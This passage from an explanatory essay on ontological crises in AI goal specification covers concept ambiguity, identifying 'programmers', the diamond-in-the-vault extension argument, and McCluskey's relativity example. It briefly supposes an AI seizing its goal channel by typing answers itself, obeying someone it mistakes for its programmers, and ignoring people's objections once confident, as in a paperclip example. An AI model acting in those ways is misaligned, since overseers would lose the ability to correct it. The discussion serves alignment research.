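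Arbital recommends asking in the case of diamond too. If a search finds several things that might be diamond, the agent should ask its programmers which one they meant instead of optimising for a mixture, especially if the candidates call for different plans. To do this, it must notice that more than one idea is plausible. Arbital illustrates the difficulty with an old fable about a neural network trained to recognise tanks from photographs. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine. A program that asked only about borderline cases might have shown people scenes of medium brightness and learned a more precise brightness threshold, when it needed to ask whether they meant tanks or sunshine.

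Asking the programmers also leads to a regress, because "programmer" is itself a concept in the old ontology that the agent has to translate. An agent that knew programmers as things made of carbon atoms may find only quantum fields in its new model. If it picks the wrong match for "programmer", it may question something other than its programmers and obey the answers.

A fixed channel, such as a particular keyboard, can partly stop the regress, because the agent can read what someone types without knowing what a programmer is made of. But whoever controls the keyboard then controls the agent's goal, and the agent might type the answers itself. Arbital suggests identifying the programmers by their causal role, as the agents that caused the AI's code. This is more robust, but it requires choosing the right link in the causal chain, since the programmers' teachers and employers also helped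 to cause the code.

If the agent asks its programmers which mapping they meant, it has to translate the question into their ontology too. Programmers who have never heard of nuclei can't say whether they want "six-proton nuclei, each bound to four others". The agent could show them samples, but this settles only the differences they can see or test for.

Asking people can't correct a list of candidate mappings that leaves out the right one. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people about colours, but no reason to listen when they say they don't want paperclips. Once it is confident of the colour, it no longer needs to ask them anything.

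### Would a safe automatic method prove too much?

People can't answer every question in advance either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers specifying a safe goal for a coding agent by listing acceptable outcomes. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes to cover enough contingencies. The paper argues that an agent's ability to generalise from the list is unlikely to make the task manageable. Designers would still like a program that learns a concept from a limited number of labelled cases and applies it safely to new ones.

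Alignment researchers responding to the diamond-in-the-vault problem have argued that such a program would be suspiciously powerful. They start with a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and a set of easy cases that people can recognise and answer without error. The program must never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". It must also correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

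The argument then repeats the process:

1. Train the program on the easy cases. It says "yes" to at least one new case.
2. Since its "yes" is always right, add that case to the labelled ones.
3. Run the method again on the larger set, using a new predictive model if necessary.
4. Keep all the earlier programs, and answer "yes" whenever any of them does.

If a suitable predictive model can always be found, nothing would stop the process before it had answered every case. A finite set of simple factual labels would then determine how to extend the concept to situations nobody had imagined.

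How a concept should extend to new cases often depends on what people want from it. Suppose a robotic surgeon could turn a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. Mirror-imaging a diamond would do no harm that its owner cared about. A program that had learned "healthy" and "in the vault" from ordinary cases would have to treat the two differently. That would require information about either how people would want to extend each concept or when to stop extending it, and both seem to depend on their values. The labels contained no such information, so the researchers conclude that the program is probably impossible. They have not proved this or shown that the repeated process would reach every case.

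One reply is that the argument is circular, because saying that every case has a true answer, including mirror-imaged dogs, already assumes that the concept has a complete extension. There could instead be true answers for only some cases, and the program could label the rest "ambiguous". A planner can keep a diamond safe without classifying every arrangement of matter, by choosing a plan under which the diamond sits in the vault in the ordinary way.

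Another critic noticed that the set of cases seems to grow during the argument. At first it contains only cases with clear answers, so a diamond ground to dust might be left out. Later it includes cases where the concept itself needs revising. The assumption that a suitable predictive model always exists is much stronger for the larger set, so it is less surprising that it leads to a strange conclusion.

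A third objection applies even when every case has an answer. Suppose people have labelled three of four cases "yes", and the correct answer for the fourth could be "yes" or "no". A program given only those three labels must respond the same way whichever answer is correct, so it will either miss a "yes" in one situation or wrongly say "yes" in the other. The predictive model might supply the missing information, but it can also leave a tie, as it did for diamond and glass.

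These replies allow for a program that extends a concept a little way and then stops. But without information about people's values, such a program, like a cautious committee, will have to stop at many harmless changes to avoid the harmful ones. For instance, it might give no answer on whether a mirror-imaged diamond is still a diamond.

### A value for people who exist now

Sometimes even the person judging the mappings doesn't know which one to prefer. In *Ontological Crises* (2018), Peter McCluskey imagines an AI whose programmer thinks in terms of Newton's physics and believes that only people who exist in the present matter morally. The programmer, the only person the AI allows to change its ethics, then dies. The AI later has to make decisions about human colonists in distant galaxies using a model based on relativity, which has no universal present.

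Whether a distant birth has already happened depends on how the observer is moving. For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, roughly the distance of Andromeda, a difference in speed of 30 kilometres per second along the line of sight changes which events there count as present by about 250 years. Two copies of the AI moving differently could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a generation of colonists mattered. The Earth's rotation alone would move the date back and forth by several years every day, so an AI on Earth would repeatedly start and stop valuing some colonists.

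McCluskey considers six ways to resolve this. The AI could:

- use the present as defined by its own motion
- adopt a standard frame of reference for everyone, much as the world adopted a standard time
- count only people whose birth it could already have observed, at least in principle
- count everyone except people born where and when a signal it sends now could reach them
- decide that the time of someone's birth never matters
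- guess what the programmer would have chosen after giving up the original view.

McCluskey thinks an AI would choose the first option if it looked only for the criterion most like the programmer's. To choose any of the others, it would have to consider why the programmer held the view. McCluskey would choose the last if the programmer would have abandoned the view, but deliberately sets up the case so that a different choice would have served some of the programmer's goals. All six options seem somewhat counter-intuitive, and the last two leave people with an unsettling lack of control over the AI's ethics.

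The decision rules don't help much. In the galaxy 2.5 million light years away, only people born more than 2.5 million years ago count under the third option, while anyone who will be born there in the next 2.5 million years also counts under the fourth. An AI that cared only about people who counted under every option would ignore all the colonists for millions of years after their birth. An AI that averaged over the options would have to decide how likely each was to be right, but no observation would provide evidence about that, and it can't ask the programmer.

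Even a living programmer might have no stable answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that someone forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to an AI, because they may choose at random and reverse their choice on another day. They therefore argue that AI systems should let people leave options unranked. If the AI insisted that a programmer as undecided as McCluskey pick one of the six, it might mistake a random choice for a considered judgement about which people matter.
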